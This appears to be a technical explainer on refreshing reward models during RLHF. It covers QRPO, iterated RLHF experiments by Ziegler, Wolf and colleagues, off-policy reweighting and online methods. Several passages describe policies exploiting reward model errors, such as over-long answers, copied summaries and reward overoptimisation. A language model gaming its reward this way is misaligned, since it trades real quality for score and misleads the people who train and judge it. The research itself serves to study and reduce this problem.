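A few fresh responses can also make the labels on old ones more informative. QRPO, an algorithm by Matrenok and colleagues, scores a stored response by the share of the reference model's responses that get the same or a lower reward. When β is 0.1, training initially makes the stored response more likely only if this share is above about 0.77.

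Suppose a stored response has a reward of 7. Nine out of ten responses from an early version of the model have a reward of 7 or less, so QRPO gives the stored response a score of 0.9 and makes it more likely. If the developers then use an improved version as the reference model, and only four out of ten of its responses have a reward of 7 or less, the stored response's score falls to 0.4 and QRPO makes it less likely, although the reward model has not changed. DPO would make no such adjustment if the response was still the better one in its pair. In the experiments with stored chat data, QRPO needed only one to three fresh responses per prompt for this comparison.

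## What happens when reward models are refreshed over several rounds of language model training?

Refreshing a reward model with comparisons of a language model's latest responses usually improves the results, though the gains shrink after a few rounds. The first reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. Training then changes the responses, and the reward model's scores become less reliable as the responses become less like the ones people compared. Developers therefore collect comparisons of the new responses, refit the reward model and train the language model again, a cycle called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF).

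Suppose the first responses are between 50 and 150 words long, and people tend to prefer the longer ones. The reward model may extend that pattern to 600 words, although nobody has compared responses of that length. The policy's responses then get longer and their scores keep rising, but readers like them less. Refitting the reward model on new comparisons between 200-word and 600-word responses would correct this error, but the refitted model may still have other errors for the next policy to exploit.

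### An early test with summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the reward model needed to be refreshed. The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. In the offline version, people judged only the starting model's responses. In the online version, people kept judging new responses during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model from scratch 19 more times, using all the labels collected so far.

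The two versions did about equally well on the style tasks, which needed only 5,000 labels. On summarisation, with 60,000 labels each, people preferred the online version's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. These figures are uncertain because results varied between training runs. For example, the online model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of the Reddit posts.

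The fresh labels also rewarded copying. The online models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and people preferred the result to human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers just checked for copying, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Continuous collection made this harder to catch, because labels from unreliable workers could enter training before anyone had checked them. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

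To keep the scale of the scores steady, they also rescaled the reward model after each refit so that the starting model's responses had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. Using a reference set that never changes keeps the zero point from drifting. Such drift can make old scores in a replay buffer misleading.

### Weekly batches at AI companies

Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, which HackerNoon reposted as *Helpful and Harmless AI Alignment Training Improves Performance on Almost All NLP Evaluations*, describes three sets of comparisons. In the first, people compared responses from the initial models. In the second, they compared responses that an early reward model had selected as the best of several. The third set came from models that Anthropic used new feedback to improve roughly every week.

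Meta's report on its *Llama 2* (2023) chat models describes 14 weekly batches of comparisons, more than a million in total. As the models improved, annotators marked many more pairs as nearly equal and fewer as clearly different. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better response 88% of the time if its reward is 2 points higher, but only 55% of the time if it is 0.2 points higher. Later batches show what the current model needs to improve, but earlier ones contain more clear contrasts, which may be a reason to keep them.

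### Four simulated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested what developers should carry over from one round to the next. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better one. The researchers fitted a much smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, to those choices and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every method eight times, for four rounds each. Because the large model could score any response, they could measure overoptimisation directly.

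They varied three parts of the process:

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, an equal sample from every round, or all of them | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only, a combination of every round's scores, or a model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | The supervised model, the latest policy, or a blend of earlier policies | The supervised model was most reliable |

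In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model still had positive true scores at that divergence, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every method.

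Keeping every comparison gave the fourth reward model 4,000 examples instead of 1,000, so its advantage could come from having more data. The equal sample tests the old comparisons more fairly because it took about 250 from each round, keeping the total at 1,000. It did slightly better than 1,000 new comparisons, so old comparisons were about as useful as new ones, at least in this experiment.

Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining the data from those rounds. Averaging the models' scores or parameters did about as well as using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from keeping all the comparisons.

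The choice of starting policy mattered most when an early round had gone wrong. With comparisons sampled in the same way, policies that continued from the previous round averaged true scores of zero or below in rounds three and four, while policies that restarted from the supervised model improved in every round. Blending the latest policy's parameters with those of its starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the runs with the worst overoptimisation did not recover.

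Further rounds are not guaranteed to converge on a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when developers train a policy on it, compare that policy's responses and refit. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated refitting converges steadily to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO can violate this condition because, when two kinds of response have almost the same score, a tiny correction to the reward model can change which kind the policy produces.

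### Keeping the data but not the policy

A comparison from the first round records which of two responses was better, so it remains correct however much the policy changes, as long as the standard for judging stays the same. The first-round policy, however, has learned to exploit the first reward model's errors, and this behavior carries over if training continues from that policy.

When a policy develops a habit, new comparisons can also contain less of the evidence needed to correct it. Suppose the first reward model overrates apologies, and each new round compares 1,000 pairs of responses. If both responses in a pair apologise, the reward for apologising cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, so the comparison can't correct it. If the policy apologises in half of its responses, about 500 pairs will contain one response with an apology and one without. That falls to about 180 pairs if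 it apologises 90% of the time, and about two at 99.9%. The example is hypothetical, but Wolf and colleagues found that the policies that kept training lost variety, and they attribute the lack of recovery to this.

Restarting from the supervised model restores the missing contrast between good and bad responses, though the first round's comparisons already contain some of it. Bad old responses can therefore help teach the reward model what to score low, even though a policy that still writes them is a poor starting point.

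Each restart also resembles a relearning test. New policies did badly in that test on HalfCheetah, probably because most of the comparisons showed skilled running. In the language model training, the first round's comparisons came from the same supervised model that each new policy started from. This may be why restarting worked well, especially when the reward model was trained on the comparisons from all rounds.

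### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model without collecting any. They give more weight to the old comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to write. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the weight is

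w = π_now(y_w|x) π_now(y_l|x) / (π_old(y_w|x) π_old(y_l|x))

Here π_old is the model that generated the responses and π_now is the current policy. The method multiplies the loss for each comparison by w and refits the reward model.

Suppose a model used to write short answers 75% of the time and long ones 25% of the time, and training has reversed those shares. Each short answer is now a third as likely as before, and each long one is three times as likely. Every stored pair has one answer that includes an example and one that doesn't. People like examples in short answers but find that they make long ones tedious.

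| Pair | Stored pairs | Example preferred | Weight per pair | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 90 | 72 | 1/9 | 10 |
| One short, one long | 60 | 30 | 1 | 60 |
| Both long | 10 | 2 | 9 | 90 |

Now suppose the reward model can learn only one score, for including an example. Without weights, the answer with the example wins 104 of 160 comparisons, so the model gives examples a reward of ln(104/56) ≈ 0.62. With weights, it wins 8 + 30 + 18 = 56 out of 160, and the reward becomes −0.62. The weights make the reward suit the answers that the policy currently writes, without changing any labels.

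A reward model that could also take length into account would learn both patterns, and with enough data it would not need reweighting. Reweighting helps when the model can't fit every judgement and has to be more accurate on some responses than on others.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries and short chat responses. An existing reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and judged the results. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses.

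| Task and model | PPO | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Chat, Pythia-1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge, two refits raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Two refits increased training time by only about 19%, because most of the training time is spent generating responses.

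### How much the weights contributed

The weights in these language model experiments were almost equal. Probabilities multiply over every token in a response, so the raw weights can become enormous. If each token becomes 5% more likely, a response of 100 tokens becomes about 131 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000. To avoid such extremes, Ackermann and colleagues used

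(w / (0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001

This expression can't exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair in which each of 200 tokens has become half as likely still gets a weight of 0.87. The other exponents tested, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for ordinary PPO.

Much of the improvement came from a separate change to the KL penalty. After each refit, the penalty keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of the original supervised model. In a single-run test on summaries, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the penalty and keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two.

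The remaining gain could come from refitting rather than from the weights, since the ablations did not include a refit with equal weights. Refitting alone could help because a new reward model makes somewhat different errors, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit. The clearest evidence that the weights help comes from a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a tiny reward model. With the full weights, the policy came close to the best reward after three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

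### When old and new responses barely overlap

Large weights make the reward model depend on a few comparisons. In the table of short and long answers, ten pairs supply 90 of the 160 units of weight. A standard measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 160² / (90/81 + 60 + 10 × 81) ≈ 29

The 160 weighted comparisons are therefore about as informative as 29 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, W. One of its two terms is

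W C √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

where C is the largest possible loss, N is the number of comparisons and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If W rises tenfold, this term stays the same only if there are 100 times as many comparisons.

A language model in theory gives every possible response some probability, so the weight always exists, but very rare responses may be missing from the data. The summary experiments used about 278,000 pairs. If the old model wrote a certain kind of response once in a million times, there is a better than even chance that none of those pairs contains it. Weighting can't make up for missing comparisons, so developers would have to collect new ones.

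The method also requires calculating how likely the old model was to write each response. Developers can do this if they kept the old model, but it may be impossible for comparisons gathered elsewhere. Weighted Preference Optimization, a 2024 variant of DPO, uses only the current model's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if the old model was equally likely to write every response. Weighted Preference Optimization still did slightly better than DPO on the summaries with Pythia-1B (a win rate of 47.0% compared with 43.7%).

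### Updating both models together

Several papers from 2026 shorten the rounds until the reward model and the policy change almost together. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a larger reward model to simulate people's choices. Their periodic method resembles the best one in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. After every 25,600 comparisons, it refits the reward model on all the data so far and restarts the policy from the supervised model. Their online method updates both models after every 64 comparisons and never restarts.

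Earlier online methods improved at first and then collapsed. Adding the same small positive number to the training signals of both responses in a pair stopped the collapse. Without this change, a response with a predicted 70% chance of beating its partner gets a signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the partner gets −0.2. The addition may help because strongly discouraging the model's own responses can shift probability towards responses that nobody has judged, but this is a guess.

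The most successful version also used 100 small networks to estimate how uncertain the reward was. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses and collected a comparison of the pair on which the networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the results that the offline method achieved with 200,000. The paper's claim of a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

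This success doesn't necessarily contradict Wolf and colleagues' finding that a policy should restart each round. They trained the policy for 6,000 steps between refits, which gave it time to exploit an error in the reward model thoroughly. With an update every 64 comparisons, feedback can correct an error before the policy learns to exploit it consistently. The policy trained with these frequent updates was also more than 20 times as large as theirs, so the two experiments don't settle how often a restart is necessary.

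Other systems try to keep the reward model current without asking for human labels at every step. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model trains on groups of the policy's responses before scoring them. If those updates rely on the reward model's earlier judgements, they could reinforce errors as well as correct them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses some human feedback to train a model that scores written critiques. At every step, it updates this model on the examples with human feedback, then uses it to score the rest.

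*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model so that the scores can follow changes in the policy. The same response can therefore get a different score after the policy changes, even if the reward model's parameters stay the same. A system that stored those scores would have to refresh them after policy updates as well as reward model updates.

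### When the standard changes

All the experiments that repeatedly refitted the reward model kept the standard for judging responses fixed. If the standard had changed before the last round run by Wolf and colleagues, 3,000 of the 4,000 comparisons would have reflected the old standard.

Reweighting by the policy's probabilities does not solve this problem. The formula for w leaves out the probability that people prefer y_w because it assumes that this probability is the same now as when they made the comparison. If it has changed, the weight needs another factor:

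w × P_new(y_w preferred) / P_old(y_w preferred)

Suppose people used to prefer long explanations in 90 of 100 comparisons, and under the new standard they would prefer them in 20. The 90 labels favouring long explanations would each get a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22, and the ten favouring short ones would each get 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted totals would be 20 and 80, which match the new standard. But ten old labels would carry 80% of the total weight, and some of them may have been mistakes. Developers would also need new judgements to estimate the 20%, and they could use those judgements to relabel the old pairs directly.

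A new standard may affect only some comparisons. If developers now want shorter explanations but still want programs that run, they can keep the labels on pairs where only one program runs and the explanations are about the same length. They would need to relabel or discard the pairs that people had judged by length.
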